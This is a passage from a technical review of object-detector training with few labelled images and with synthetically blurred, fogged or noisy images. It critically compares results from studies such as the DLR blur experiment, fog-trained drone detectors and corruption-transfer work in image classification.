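*A Closer Look at Cross-Domain Few-Shot Object Detection* (Yu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) reports results over three draws of the training images for ODinW-13, a benchmark of 13 varied datasets. "Few-shot" means that the detector gets few labelled examples of each class, usually between one and ten. With one example per class, SAM 3, a large pre-trained model that accepts text prompts, scored 63.0 mAP with a spread of 2.4 points across the draws. With ten examples, the spread was 0.2. These figures are averages over the 13 datasets, which hides variation on individual datasets, and an engineer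 building a product usually has only one. If the datasets vary independently, a spread of 2.4 points in the average corresponds to roughly 2.4 × √13, or nearly nine points, on a single dataset.

The swimmer study ran each setting with eight seeds. The reported standard error of 0.8 points implies that single runs typically differed from their mean by about two points of mAP. Doubling the batch size also changed mAP by about two points, which was not statistically significant. At this scale, a two-point gain between two single runs is very weak evidence of a real improvement.

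Models that perform similarly on familiar images can also perform very differently on new ones. In Lenhard and colleagues' experiment, YOLOv8l and YOLOv9c missed 10.5% and 10.7% of the drones in the public collection, but 16.6% and 40.6% of those among the trees.

More training examples don't reliably improve a detector. *The Second Challenge on Cross-Domain Few-Shot Object Detection at NTIRE 2026* (Qiu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which teams adapted detectors to underwater scenes, car parks and damaged cars. Seven of the 15 teams in the main track scored lower on the underwater images with ten examples per class than with five.

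### Missing classes and missing conditions

In *Towards Robust Training Datasets for Machine Learning with Ontologies*, Vonderhaar, Elvira and colleagues (2024) deliberately left gaps in a training set. They first used an ontology, a structured list of concepts and the relations between them, to specify which emergency vehicles and image conditions the set should contain. They then trained YOLOv8 on three sets of 504 images: a full one, one without tow trucks and one without haze.

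The detector trained on the full set correctly identified 15 of 16 tow trucks, and the one trained without any tow trucks identified none. This failure was inevitable because a detector with a fixed list of classes can't learn to report a class that has no training examples. An ordinary test would not have revealed the problem if the test images also lacked tow trucks, but counting the images against a written list of classes would.

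Haze had a weaker effect. The detector trained on the full set was right on 10 of 15 hazy pictures, and the one trained without hazy images was right on 6, mostly those with light haze. Chance could easily produce a difference of four pictures, and the full set contained only 20 hazy images. Without them, overall precision was higher (0.74 against 0.41) and recall was lower (0.46 against 0.59). Removing 20 pictures is unlikely to explain such a large change in precision, which looks more like the run-to-run variation described above.

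Even in the full set, software had added most of the blur and haze to clear photographs. A small dataset also has few images of each combination of object and condition. Six kinds of vehicle in clear, hazy, blurred and dark versions make 24 combinations, so 504 images would average 21 for each, and those 21 would also have to cover differences in viewpoint and background.

### Confidence scores that mean less

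A detector is well calibrated if boxes that score 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. With few training images, a network can fit every example almost perfectly, so training pushes its scores towards certainty, with few counterexamples to correct them.

Yu and colleagues fine-tuned detectors, each on a few examples from one of five datasets (insects, clip art, aerial scenes, industrial defects and underwater life). They then added test images from the other four datasets, which contained none of the detector's target objects. Every detector's mAP fell, because it reported objects in the unrelated images with scores high enough to rank among its correct detections. The drop was larger for detectors trained on fewer examples.

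Yu and colleagues partly reversed the drop by changing the decoder, the last part of a DETR-style detector. Normally the decoder's six layers refine the boxes one after another. In their version, one layer runs first, the other five then run in parallel, and the detector averages the predictions of all six. During training, the parallel layers sometimes get different random inputs, so they learn to give different predictions where the evidence is weak. The experiment measures overconfidence only through its effect on mAP, so it doesn't show how likely a box scoring 0.8 is to be correct.

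The swimmer results contain another sign of unreliable scores. Alongside mAP, the paper reports F1, which combines precision P and recall R at a single confidence threshold as 2PR / (P + R). The best model had an mAP of 98.1 but an F1 of only 0.62. A precision-recall curve with that much area under it must pass through a point where F1 is at least about 0.9. The detector could therefore separate swimmers from water very well, but the threshold used was far from the best value. Finding that value takes more labelled images, which a team with a small dataset may not have.

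### What pre-training supplies

The backbone of YOLOv5l, a mid-sized detector, has 26.6 million parameters. A training set with ten examples of each of five classes has 50 labelled boxes, far too few to train the backbone unless pre-training has already given most of those parameters useful values.

Pretraining can help even when its object classes don't exactly match those in the new task. COCO labels people but not swimmers, yet starting from COCO weights raised the swimmer detector's mAP from 57.5 to 68.5 and its F1 from 0.17 to 0.35.

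Engineers often freeze part of the network, leaving its values unchanged while the rest learns. This prevents a handful of images from overwriting general features. Yu and colleagues first freeze the encoder, which processes the image features, and train the remaining layers. When progress stalls, they unfreeze everything and continue. This raised average mAP on six unfamiliar datasets from 30.8 to 33.3 with one example per class, but made no difference with ten (47.1 both ways). *Prompt-Driven Simulation with Feature Perturbation for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Object Detection* (2026) describes retraining a text-prompted detector's image backbone and the parts that combine image with text, while freezing the rest. In a model built like Grounding DINO, that mainly protects the part that processes the class names.

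Pre-training helps much less when its images showed nothing like the new object or came from a different kind of sensor. Robicheaux and colleagues chose their 100 datasets to expose this problem. Some use X-ray or thermal images. Others have class names that don't describe what the object looks like, such as acronyms or the volleyball moves "block" and "set". Grounding DINO, prompted only with class names, scored 49.2 mAP on ODinW-13 but about 16 on these datasets, although both collections come from the same website. On difficult medical datasets, it scored below 2.

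Two of the datasets in Yu and colleagues' tests suggest that a detector can lack two separate things, the name of a class and knowledge of its appearance. On close-up photographs of insects, their detector scored 7.3 with no examples, 49.1 with one per class and 79.2 with ten. It could probably already pick out the insects' legs and wings, and needed only to connect each shape with a name. On industrial defects, the scores for the same numbers of examples were 1.2, 15.5 and 28.4. A faint mark on a surface has no familiar parts and often no clear outline, so the detector had to learn the appearance as well as the name.

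### Scores with one, five and ten examples

The table gives mAP for several pre-trained detectors. CD-FSOD is the group of six unfamiliar datasets, and RF100-VL is Robicheaux and colleagues' benchmark.

| Benchmark | Detector | No examples | 1 per class | 5 per class | 10 per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CD-FSOD | ViTDet, plain fine-tuning | – | 5.4 | 16.9 | 19.4 |
| CD-FSOD | Domain-RAG | – | 33.6 | 42.7 | 45.4 |
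| CD-FSOD | Yu and colleagues | 20.8 | 34.9 | 45.0 | 47.9 |
| ODinW-13 | SAM 3 | 59.9 | 63.0 | 69.1 | 71.6 |
| ODinW-13 | Yu and colleagues | 55.3 | 63.1 | 67.6 | 68.6 |
| RF100-VL | Detic | 9.5 | – | – | 22.8 |
| RF100-VL | SAM 3 | 14.3 | – | – | 35.7 |
| RF100-VL | Yu and colleagues | 15.7 | – | – | 41.9 |

The starting model matters more than the examples. ViTDet, which does not use text, scored below 20 after training on ten examples per class. *Learning Multi-Modal Prototypes for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Object Detection* (2026) reports that Grounding DINO scored 20.7 on the same datasets when given only the class names. The training method matters too. Yu and colleagues started from an open version of Grounding DINO. With standard fine-tuning, the same model reached 33.6 on RF100-VL, eight points below their result. Their comparison with SAM 3 is less fair, because the SAM 3 runs did not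 use the separate validation images to choose the best version of the model.

An average dataset in RF100-VL contains more than 13,000 labelled objects, and ten examples per class come to about 56 of them. Grounding DINO scored 62.3 in Robinson and colleagues' tests when trained on the full sets. With fewer than 1% of the labels, Yu and colleagues therefore got a little over half of the improvement that full training brings. The remaining gap of 20 points is large for a detector that has to find people or obstacles. Scores on medical images rose from 2.1 to only 25.8, the lowest of the seven groups, while scores on industrial images rose from 10.3 to 46.7.

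The winners of Qiu and colleagues' competition raised their underwater score only from 57.0 with one example per class to 58.1 with ten. They cut out the labelled objects, altered them and pasted them back at different sizes and places before fine-tuning a text-prompted detector. They found that the detector located most objects but often gave them the wrong class, so they added a second large model, Qwen3-VL, to check the labels. Another team's scores were identical with one, five and ten examples, which suggests that its method did not use them. That team still finished ninth of 15.

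In a separate track, where teams could train detectors only on COCO, the best underwater score with one example was 24.5. The organisers acknowledge that they can't tell which images the large web-trained models were trained on, so those images may have included the main track's targets. The lower score of 24.5 may be the better guide for an object that is rare both on the web and in the training set.

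### Rendered and generated images

A game engine can render a drone in front of any building, in any light, and record its exact position, so nobody has to label the images by hand. Rendered images differ from real ones in texture, light and noise, and detectors trained on them usually lose accuracy in real use. Researchers call this the simulation-reality gap, and a common remedy is to add some real images to the training set.

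Lenhard and colleagues compared two training sets. The smaller had 10,446 rendered images with three drone models, designed to resemble their test site. The larger had 131,238 rendered images with 13 drone models and 58 camera positions, plus the 5,200 real images from the public collection, which made up about 4% of the total. These are the results for an ordinary YOLOv5l on real images:

| Training set | Buildings: drones missed | Buildings: false share of detections | Trees: drones missed | Trees: false share of detections |
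|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, rendered only | 46.3% | 50.0% | 74.5% | 29.0% |
| Large, rendered plus real | 24.1% | 2.5% | 37.6% | 2.5% |

With the larger training set, misses fell by about half and false alarms almost disappeared. The cause is less clear, because that set had more images, more variety and some real photographs. No run used the large rendered set alone, so the experiment can't show how much the 4% of images that were real contributed. Still, the broad collection beat a small one built to look like the test site. In one version of the team's combined detector, however, misses near buildings fell from 44.9% to 20.5% while false alarms rose from 6.6% to 16.6% of detections.

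Image generators, which produce pictures from a text description or an example, are a newer source of training data. Domain-RAG, in the earlier table, keeps the real labelled object and generates new backgrounds around it. *Free-Lunch Augmentation by Revisiting Diffusion-Based Data Generation for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Object Detection* (2026) reports modest gains from adding generated images when there is one real example per class. ViTDet's average score rose from 5.4 to 6.5, but its score on aerial scenes fell from 12.9 to 9.6. Generators also learn from existing pictures, so they are likely to be weakest on rare objects, where engineers most need more images.

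### Are detectors trained on few images more fragile?

In *YOLO Object Detectors for Robotics*, the models trained on a small set of tool pictures withstood blur better than those trained on COCO's 118,000 images.

The tool set had 439 training images of 23 kinds of tool, all taken with one camera in even light against a smooth background. Augmentation turned these into 12,292 images, and average mAP on clean test images rose from around 61 to around 81. Training ran for 50 passes through the data in both cases, so training on the augmented set took 28 times as many steps, and part of the gain may come from the longer training.

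The team attributes the resistance to blur partly to these simple scenes, which is plausible because blur removes narrow objects first. On clean images, the best and worst models differed by only 2.3 points on the tools, compared with 21 on COCO, which also suggests that the tool task is easy.

But the team acknowledges that the tool models had also trained on blurred pictures. The team had versions trained without augmentation, which could have separated the two explanations, but tested them only on clean images.

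Image size is another possible cause. The software blurred the tool pictures at full resolution and then shrank them to fit the detector. Shrinking a picture to a third of its width also shrinks a 35-pixel blur to about 12 pixels. The paper doesn't give the camera's resolution, but its noise tests suggest that the pictures shrank considerably. Under strong noise, the YOLO models scored between 75 and 79 when the software shrank each image by averaging patches of pixels, and between 22 and 29 with the usual method, which samples only a few neighbouring pixels. Averaging can cancel that much noise only if each new pixel combines many old ones. Most COCO images are already close to the detector's input size, so the same nominal blur would have been more severe on them.

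Brightness had the reverse effect. The tool models, trained on changes between 75% and 120% of normal brightness, did badly when test images were made two to four times brighter or dimmed to 10% to 50% of normal. The COCO models coped much better. A small training set seems to leave a detector vulnerable to changes in whatever didn't vary in it, which for the tools was the lighting.

None of these studies trains one detector on smaller and smaller samples of the same dataset, with several seeds for each size, and tests every version on the same degraded images. That experiment would separate the effect of the number of images from the effects of scene simplicity and augmentation. All three changed together in the robotics comparison.

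## What training on degraded images achieves

The tool detectors in *YOLO Object Detectors for Robotics* had been trained on blurred images, which may be why blur reduced their accuracy so little. A more direct test is to train one detector several times, with a different share of degraded images each time, and compare the results on clean and degraded images. Several groups did this in 2025 and 2026 with blur, fog and noise. Their detectors all regained a good part of the lost accuracy, but the best share of images to degrade differed between studies.

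### Choosing the degradation, its severity and its share

*Structuring a Training Strategy to Robustify Perception Models with Realistic Image Augmentations* (Hammam, Krishnaswami Sreedhar and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure for training perception models for automated driving. Engineers test the existing model to find the conditions in which it does badly, use software to imitate those conditions in clear-weather images, fine-tune the model on the altered images, and test it again. Because software can produce any number of altered training images, engineers can save the few real images of bad conditions for validation and testing. Hammam and colleagues found that the best recipe depends on the model and the data, so engineers can't simply copy a published one.

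The training images should be degraded in the same ways as the images the detector will receive in use. This training may or may not make the detector robust to other kinds of degradation.

Severity is harder to choose because the usual levels from 1 to 5 have no fixed meaning, as Becker and colleagues showed. A physical quantity is a better guide. For motion blur, the width of the smear equals the speed of the picture across the sensor multiplied by the exposure time. With a 30-millisecond exposure, a 45-pixel smear means the picture is moving at 1,500 pixels per second. If the image is 416 pixels wide, an object moving at that speed crosses the frame in less than 0.3 seconds. A team that knows its camera and its vehicle's speed can work out whether this much blur will ever occur.

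The share is the fraction of training images that the software degrades. Each degraded image normally replaces its clean original, so the training set stays the same size. The labelled boxes don't move. Some teams choose which images to degrade before training starts, so the detector trains on only one version of each image. Others choose again for every batch, the small group of images that the network processes at once, so over many passes through the data the detector trains on both clean and degraded versions of the same scene.

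### The DLR blur experiment

In *Pollution with Purpose* (2025), Etzold, Kosack and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) tested both the severity of degradation and the share of degraded images in one experiment. They fine-tuned YOLO11n, the smallest YOLO11 model, on part of the PASCAL VOC 2012 benchmark. They kept 2,055 images of people, cars, buses, bicycles, motorbikes and trains, left out objects that the benchmark marks as difficult, and shrank every image so its longer side measured 416 pixels. The split was 1,439 images for training, 308 for validation and 308 for testing.

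The blur replaced each pixel with the average of k neighbours in its row, which is also the formula for sideways motion blur. The team trained one detector for each combination of blur width (k = 3, 9, 15, 21 or 27 pixels) and share of training images blurred (10, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%), and blurred the validation images in the same way. They also trained one detector only on clean images for comparison, making 31. They repeated this with ten random seeds, each with a new split of the images, for a total of 310 detectors. They tested each one on clean images and on eight fully blurred test sets with k from 3 to 45, so the three heaviest blurs were stronger than any in training.

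| Training images | mAP, clean test | mAP, mean of eight blurred tests | mAP, heaviest blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| All clean | 0.92 | 0.33 | 0.042 |
| 80% blurred, k = 27 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.69 |

The detector trained on clean images dropped to a score of about 0.5 at a blur of 15 pixels and found almost nothing at 45 pixels. Blurring 80% of the training images at the strongest training level lowered the score on clean images by 0.048 and raised it by 0.648 at the heaviest test blur. That gain recovered about three-quarters of the score lost to blur, at a blur width not used in training.

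The starting score of 0.92 is surprisingly high for an average over IoU thresholds up to 0.95. Even the largest YOLO26 reaches only 0.575 on COCO by the same measure. Using six familiar classes and removing difficult objects would make the task easier, but probably not by enough to explain the gap, and the paper doesn't comment on the high score. The differences between the detectors are safer to rely on than the absolute scores because every detector went through the same test.

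### Why a little blur goes a long way

For every blur width above 3 pixels, average accuracy on blurred images rose most when the share of blurred images in the training data went from 0 to 10%. It rose only moderately as the share increased from 10% to 80%.

Ten per cent of the training set is 144 images, with about 500 labelled objects. YOLO11n had already learned from COCO what a bus is, which so few images could not have taught it. It only had to learn how familiar shapes look after one averaging operation. Because the operation is the same in every image, 144 examples cover it nearly as well as 1,151.

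The detector may have learned, among other things, where to draw the box around a blurred object. Under the heaviest blur, a car 100 pixels wide becomes a smear 144 pixels wide. A box around the whole smear has an IoU of 100/144, or 0.69, with the true box, and counts as correct at only four of the ten thresholds in the mAP score. The training labels still mark the car's real edges, so a detector trained on blurred images can learn to place its box inside the smear.

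The width of the training blur mattered too. For a given share of blurred training images, the best detector at each test width was the one trained with that same width. When the test blur was wider than any used in training, the detector trained with the widest blur did best. Detectors trained with 3-pixel blur got worse almost as fast as the one trained only on clean images, because a 3-pixel blur barely changes the picture. Training with a strong blur also helped with weaker ones, as long as the training set still included some clean images.

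By contrast, blurring every training image at k = 27 lowered mAP on clean images by 0.813, to about 0.11. Detectors trained this way did best at the exact blur width they had trained on and got worse on both sharper and more blurred images.

When every training image is blurred, training does not penalise changes that improve the network's results on blurred images but ruin them on sharp ones, so fine-tuning can overwrite what the network had learned from COCO's sharp photographs. Batch normalisation probably adds to the damage. It rescales the network's features using averages collected during training, and averages from blurred images are wrong for the much stronger edges in sharp ones. The validation images were also all blurred, so using them to choose the best version of the detector could not reveal the problem. When 80% of the training images were blurred, the remaining 288 clean images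 prevented nearly all of the damage. With 3-pixel blur in every image, the loss on sharp images was only 0.019, because the training images were still almost sharp.

### The robustness measure r

Etzold and colleagues sum up each detector with a measure they call r:

r = 1 − (clean mAP − degraded mAP)

They average the degraded mAP over the eight blurred test sets. For the clean-trained detector, r = 1 − (0.92 − 0.325) = 0.405. For the detector trained with 80% blurred images, the gap is 0.061 and r is 0.939. (The paper prints the averaged formula in two forms that are not equivalent. The reported values match the one given here.)

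The measure depends only on the gap between the two scores, which can be small because both scores are low. The table adds two invented detectors to show this. Its last column divides degraded mAP by clean mAP, as rPC does.

| Detector | Clean mAP | Degraded mAP | r | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLR, clean training | 0.92 | 0.325 | 0.405 | 35% |
| DLR, 80% blurred | 0.872 | 0.811 | 0.939 | 93% |
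| Invented, mediocre | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 50% |
| Invented, nearly useless | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | 100% |

A detector that misses almost everything in all conditions gets a perfect r of 1, and so does one that never returns a box. The mediocre detector scores more than twice as high as DLR's clean-trained one, although it is worse on both clean and blurred images. Dividing the scores instead of subtracting them narrows that gap but still gives the useless detector a perfect score. An r above 1 means that a detector does better on degraded images than on clean ones, as did every detector trained only on images blurred by 9 pixels or more. An engineer who picked the highest r would therefore have chosen a detector that had nearly stopped working on sharp images. Etzold and colleagues acknowledge that r doesn't reflect the level of performance and advise reading it together with both mAP scores.

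### How far the DLR result reaches

The ten seeds make it unlikely that the main result is due to chance, but the experiment covers only one small model and one artificial blur. The smear is always horizontal, equally wide for near and distant objects, and free of the noise and darkness that often come with real motion blur. The same formula blurred the training and test images, so the detector was tested on the kind of damage it was trained on, even when the blur was wider than in training. Etzold and colleagues list real blur as the next thing to test. They also mention first results with Gaussian noise that seem to agree, but give no figures.

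All six classes are among the 80 that YOLO11n had already learned from COCO. That prior training may be why 144 blurred images were enough. If so, the same number may not be enough for an object the detector was not trained on, such as an unusual piece of airport equipment.

The DLR paper also reports only the mean over the six classes. In the airport test by Vidimlic and colleagues, training on altered images recovered most of the lost average accuracy but only about a third of the accuracy lost on people. A team that needs to detect pedestrians can't tell from the DLR figures whether accuracy on people also recovered less than the average.

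### Foggy training images for drone detection

Pouladi and colleagues ran a similar experiment with fog. They trained 15 YOLO11 detectors to find small drones, one for each combination of three model sizes and five proportions of foggy training images (0, 30, 50, 70 and 100%). Each foggy image had one of five fog densities, chosen at random, so a single detector trained on everything from thin haze to near-total fog. They used 80% of the 5,834 images for training.

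The biggest improvement came from adding any foggy images to the training data, as with DLR's blur, and the differences between higher shares of foggy images were smaller. The gain was mostly in recall, which fog had reduced the most. Accuracy also varied less across fog densities.

The team then ran some of the detectors with two trackers on video from a different collection. They also removed fog from the foggy videos with DehazeFormer, a network they trained on pairs of clear and foggy pictures. The table gives the mean tracking score over four videos for one of the trackers, where 1 is perfect.

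| Detector | Foggy share in training | Clear video | Heaviest fog | Heaviest fog, restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11n (small) | 0% | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| YOLO11n | 50% | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| YOLO11n | 100% | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| YOLO11s (medium) | 0% | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| YOLO11s | 50% | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| YOLO11s | 100% | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| YOLO11m (large) | 0% | 0.64 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
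| YOLO11m | 50% | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| YOLO11m | 100% | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.54 |

In the heaviest fog, training on foggy images multiplied the score by three to seven. Restoring the video helped all three detectors trained on clean images, but none matched a fog-trained detector of the same size on the raw foggy video. For the fog-trained detectors, restoration raised the mean score in two cases and lowered it in four. These detectors had learned what drones look like in fog, and the restored images were no longer foggy but not fully clear.

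Restoration can also create new errors. On one video, the clean-trained YOLO11m detected nothing in the heaviest fog and scored 0. After restoration it scored −0.58, which is possible only if it raised many false alarms. The usual measures of image quality can stay high despite small errors around a distant drone, because they average over the whole picture and the drone covers only a few pixels. On a separate set of drone pictures, the structural similarity (SSIM) between DehazeFormer's output and the clear original was still 0.95 out of 1 in the heaviest fog.

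The choice between 50% and 100% fog is less clear. The medium detector did better in the heaviest fog with 100%, the large one did better with 50%, and the small one showed little difference. Four videos and one training run per setting are too few to settle it.

Training only on foggy images did not ruin performance in clear air, whereas training only on blurred images ruined DLR's detectors. The likely reason is that the fog varied in density. The lightest fog lets most of the light through even from the farthest point in the picture, so a "100% foggy" training set still contains many nearly clear images. In DLR's worst case, every image had the same 27-pixel smear. A team that varies the severity down to almost nothing can probably train on a high share of degraded images with less risk.

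### When more noise made things worse

In the DLR experiment, raising the share of blurred training images kept improving results on blurred tests, at least up to 80%. *An Empirical Study on the Robustness of YOLO Models* (Nabahirwa, Song and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite with noise in underwater images. The study used 10,000 labelled pictures of sea urchins, sea cucumbers, scallops and starfish. It first tested detectors trained on unaltered images under several simulated conditions, of which noise did the most harm and blue and green tints did little. It then trained YOLOv12m with noise in 0, 10 or 66% of each batch.

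| Noisy share in training | Clean mAP | Noisy mAP | Recall on noisy images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.504 | 0.151 | 0.241 |
| 10% | 0.505 | 0.298 | 0.447 |
| 66% | 0.415 | 0.259 | 0.413 |

When 10% of the training images contained noise, the detector recovered about 40% of the mAP it had lost to noise, and its mAP on clean images did not fall. It still missed more than half of the animals in noisy images, compared with about a third in clean ones. Training with noise in 66% of the images gave worse results on both noisy and clean images.

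What each detector had learned before training on degraded images may explain the difference from DLR's result. Nabahirwa and colleagues trained their detectors from scratch, so the network had to learn to recognise scallops and cope with noise from the same images. At a 66% share of noisy images, only about a third of the training images were clean, and training lasted at most 60 passes. Noise also hides fine texture, which was the most consistent predictor of detection accuracy in their analysis. DLR's detector could already recognise its six classes well, so it could manage with fewer sharp images.

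This explanation is untested, and the study reports only one result per setting, with no spread between runs. The clean-trained detector's mAP at an IoU of 0.5 on noisy images is 0.192 in one comparison and 0.292 in another, so the test noise may have changed between experiments. The drop from 0.505 to 0.415 on clean images is large enough to suggest a real effect, but the difference between 0.298 and 0.259 on noisy images could be chance.

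The same study contains another case of a detector losing its old skill. The team fine-tuned a trained YOLOv12 on images that a separate network had enhanced to look clearer. Its mAP rose from 0.631 to 0.717 on enhanced images but fell from 0.504 to 0.395 on the originals. Fine-tuning can therefore cause this loss even when the new images look clearer, if they differ from the old ones and the old ones are left out of the training.

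### What image classification adds

Another DLR study, *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues, 2026), tested more combinations on a simpler task. Its network, a ResNet-18, had to name the object in an image but not locate it. The images came from CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. The researchers tried Gaussian noise, salt-and-pepper noise (a form of impulse noise) and Gaussian blur. They tested each at three strengths and with nine shares of degraded training images, from 0 to 100%, and ran every setting ten times.

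Raising the share to 5 to 10% produced most of the gain, and the curves flattened beyond that. This agrees with the blur and underwater results, and it is more convincing than the underwater study alone because it rests on ten runs.

Training on degraded images restored more accuracy for some types of degradation than for others. Under the strongest salt-and-pepper noise, which altered 20% of the pixels, a network trained on clean images was about 25% accurate. Adding noise to 10 to 20% of the training images raised this to about 91%, close to the network's accuracy on clean images. Under the strongest blur, accuracy rose from about 20% to a little over 80%. Training also failed to restore full accuracy under strong Gaussian noise.

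This makes sense because salt-and-pepper noise leaves four pixels in five unchanged, and the damaged ones stand out as pure black or white. A network can learn to ignore the damaged pixels and fill them in from their neighbours. Blur and Gaussian noise alter every pixel and permanently remove some detail. Training teaches a network to use the remaining information better, but it can't recover a pedestrian whose outline has disappeared from the image.

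The loss of accuracy on clean pictures followed a similar pattern. Salt-and-pepper noise lowered clean accuracy by about one percentage point at most, from 92% to 91%, while the stronger blurs lowered it much more as their share of the training images rose. The paper's main advice, that including 10% noisy images helps with almost no loss of clean accuracy, holds for the settings it tested. A network that classifies thumbnails doesn't have to find a small object in a large scene or place a box around it, so the percentages themselves won't carry over to a detector.

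### When the cost on clean images is worth paying

Not every study finds that training on degraded images lowers accuracy on ordinary ones. In *Enhancing Object Detection Robustness* (2023), Premakumara, Jalaian and colleagues retrained four detectors with altered brightness in 20, 50 or 70% of their COCO training images. At 70%, all four scored 1 to 5 points higher on ordinary COCO images than before. However, the study reports a starting mAP of 73.6 on COCO for one version of DETR from 2020, well above the 60 that RF-DETR passed in 2025. The scoring must differ from the usual procedure in some way, so the improvement is weak evidence that the training doesn't reduce accuracy on ordinary images.

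Where there is a cost, its importance depends on how often the camera's images are degraded. DLR's detector with 80% blurred training images lost 0.048 on clean pictures and gained about 0.49 on average over the eight blurred test sets. If a fraction p of the images in use are blurred, the average mAP improves when

0.49p > 0.048(1 − p)

which is true when p is above about 0.09. A drone that shakes in flight may well have blur in more than 9% of its frames. A fixed camera above a factory floor may not, and a smaller share or a weaker training blur would suit it better.

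This sum assumes that all eight blur widths are equally common and that a lost point of mAP matters equally in every condition. Neither assumption is likely to hold in a safety-critical role. If a vehicle slows down or stops when its images are badly blurred, missing a pedestrian in a sharp image at full speed is more dangerous than missing one in a blurred image, so the small loss on clean images deserves more weight. In search work, the crew may have to fly in poor visibility, and a detector that still works there is preferable even if it misses a few more targets on clear days.

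### Aligning features for clean and degraded images

All of these experiments train the detector on degraded images using only the correct boxes as labels. When software has made the degraded image, the clean original is also available, and some methods use it.

Pham (2026), in *Task-Sensitive Geometry of Representation Transfer for Object Detection under Image Degradation*, trained one YOLO11s detector, the teacher, on clean driving images. A second detector, the student, received noisy copies of the same scenes. At one stage inside each network, the image has become a grid of 40 by 40 positions with 256 numbers at each. During training, the student paid a penalty for wrong boxes and another for any difference between its numbers and the teacher's at the same position:

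total loss = detection loss + λ × feature difference

The weight λ sets how strongly the student has to imitate the teacher. After training, the student runs without the teacher and needs no clean image.

The training set had 1,500 street scenes, each with three strengths of Gaussian noise. A student model trained on the noisy images without a teacher reached an mAP of 0.184, and adding a teacher raised this to 0.208. With the teacher, mAP also rose from 0.181 to 0.194 on a separate set of noisy images and from 0.117 to 0.136 on real pictures of bad weather and darkness. These gains are in addition to those from training on noisy images alone, but they are small and come from a single random seed. For RT-DETR, a transformer detector, the gain was 0.016 with a 95% confidence interval from −0.005 to +0.039, so there may be no gain.

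Pham also examined individual objects that the student trained without a teacher had missed. Alignment recovered 42% of those the teacher detected in the clean image, but only 5.5% of those it did not. This is to be expected, since a teacher has little information to pass on about an object it can't detect.

The aligned student also missed 976 objects that the student without a teacher had found, about one in eight. Some of these losses would occur between any two training runs, and Pham doesn't compare two runs without a teacher to show how many. Even so, a detector with a better average score can miss a pedestrian that the old one found, and a team replacing one with the other has to test for that.

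To see whether imitation was discarding something useful, Pham took the features of the student without a teacher and split them into two parts. If n is that student's list of numbers at one position and t is the teacher's, the part of n that points the same way as t is

e = (n·t / t·t) t

and the remainder is c = n − e. Pham rotated c to fit the aligned student's features and added it at the positions of the 976 lost objects. This brought back 129 of them, while random changes of the same size brought back 42. Among 7,115 objects that both students had found, the two kinds of change did about equally little harm, removing 33 and 37. The noisy images had therefore taught the first student something useful that the clean teacher's features did not contain.

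This correction can't be used on a working vehicle, because it requires the clean image and the true position of each object. Pham instead tried several ways of building the idea into training. The best scored 0.212, compared with 0.208 for plain alignment, a difference too small to count as an improvement.

Alignment also requires a clean version of every degraded training image. When software adds noise or fog to an image, the original is the clean version, but a camera filming a street in real fog records only the foggy image.

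## Whether the gains hold in real weather and unfamiliar scenes

In nearly all of these experiments, the same software degraded both the training and test images. On the road, a detector has to work in real fog, often with a different camera from the one that took the training images. Some of the gains hold under that change, and others almost disappear. The simplest case to study is a detector trained on one synthetic corruption and tested on another, because only the kind of damage changes.

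### From one corruption to another

The clearest experiments come from image classification. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues trained separate ResNet-50 networks on images with different distortions to sort photographs into 16 classes, such as car, dog and chair (*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, 2018). On the distortion they had trained on, the networks were more accurate than people who saw each picture for a fifth of a second. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise performed close to chance on uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount. Training on uniform noise helped just as little with salt-and-pepper noise, although the two look much alike to people.

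Training on more kinds of distortion did not solve the problem. Two networks each learned to handle the eight distortions they were trained on, but on the one noise left out of their training, they were right only 11 to 14% of the time. Guessing would give about 6%, and a network trained on that noise exceeded 70%.

Ignoring pure black and white pixels probably works against salt-and-pepper noise, but it doesn't help against uniform noise, which makes every pixel slightly wrong. The uniform-noise pictures were also grey and had only 30% of their normal contrast, so the two conditions differed in more than the type of noise.

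Sometimes training on one alteration does help with another. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, argue that this depends on how similar the two look to a trained network. For any alteration t, let f(t) be the average change that it makes to the network's features. The distance between a training recipe and a test corruption c is then

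distance = min over a of ‖f(a) − f̄(c)‖

where a runs over a large sample of the alterations that the recipe can produce, and f̄(c) is the average of f over random versions of the corruption. The formula takes the closest alteration, not the average one, because a network can learn from rare examples. When Mintun and colleagues trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until its share of the mixture was almost zero. That fits the detectors in the previous section, which gained most from the first 10% of degraded images.

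They then built 512 training recipes from nine simple alterations, such as shifts and colour changes. For 12 of the 15 standard corruptions, the recipes most similar to a corruption also tended to have the lowest error on it (a rank correlation above 0.6). Some recipes overlay shifted copies of an image, which looks like motion blur, and networks trained that way handled motion blur much better without having trained on it. The 2019 detection benchmark bans training with its own corruptions but not with close imitations, so a high mPC can still come partly from training on images that resemble the test corruptions.

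To test how much the gains depended on training images resembling the test images, Mintun and colleagues made ten new corruptions that were unlike the standard 15 but about as hard. An ordinary network misclassified 58% of the images in each set. The table shows how many percentage points each training method lowered that error rate by.

| Training method | Standard corruptions | Dissimilar corruptions |
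|---|---|---|
| Noise in square patches | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| Stylised images | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| AutoAugment | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 |

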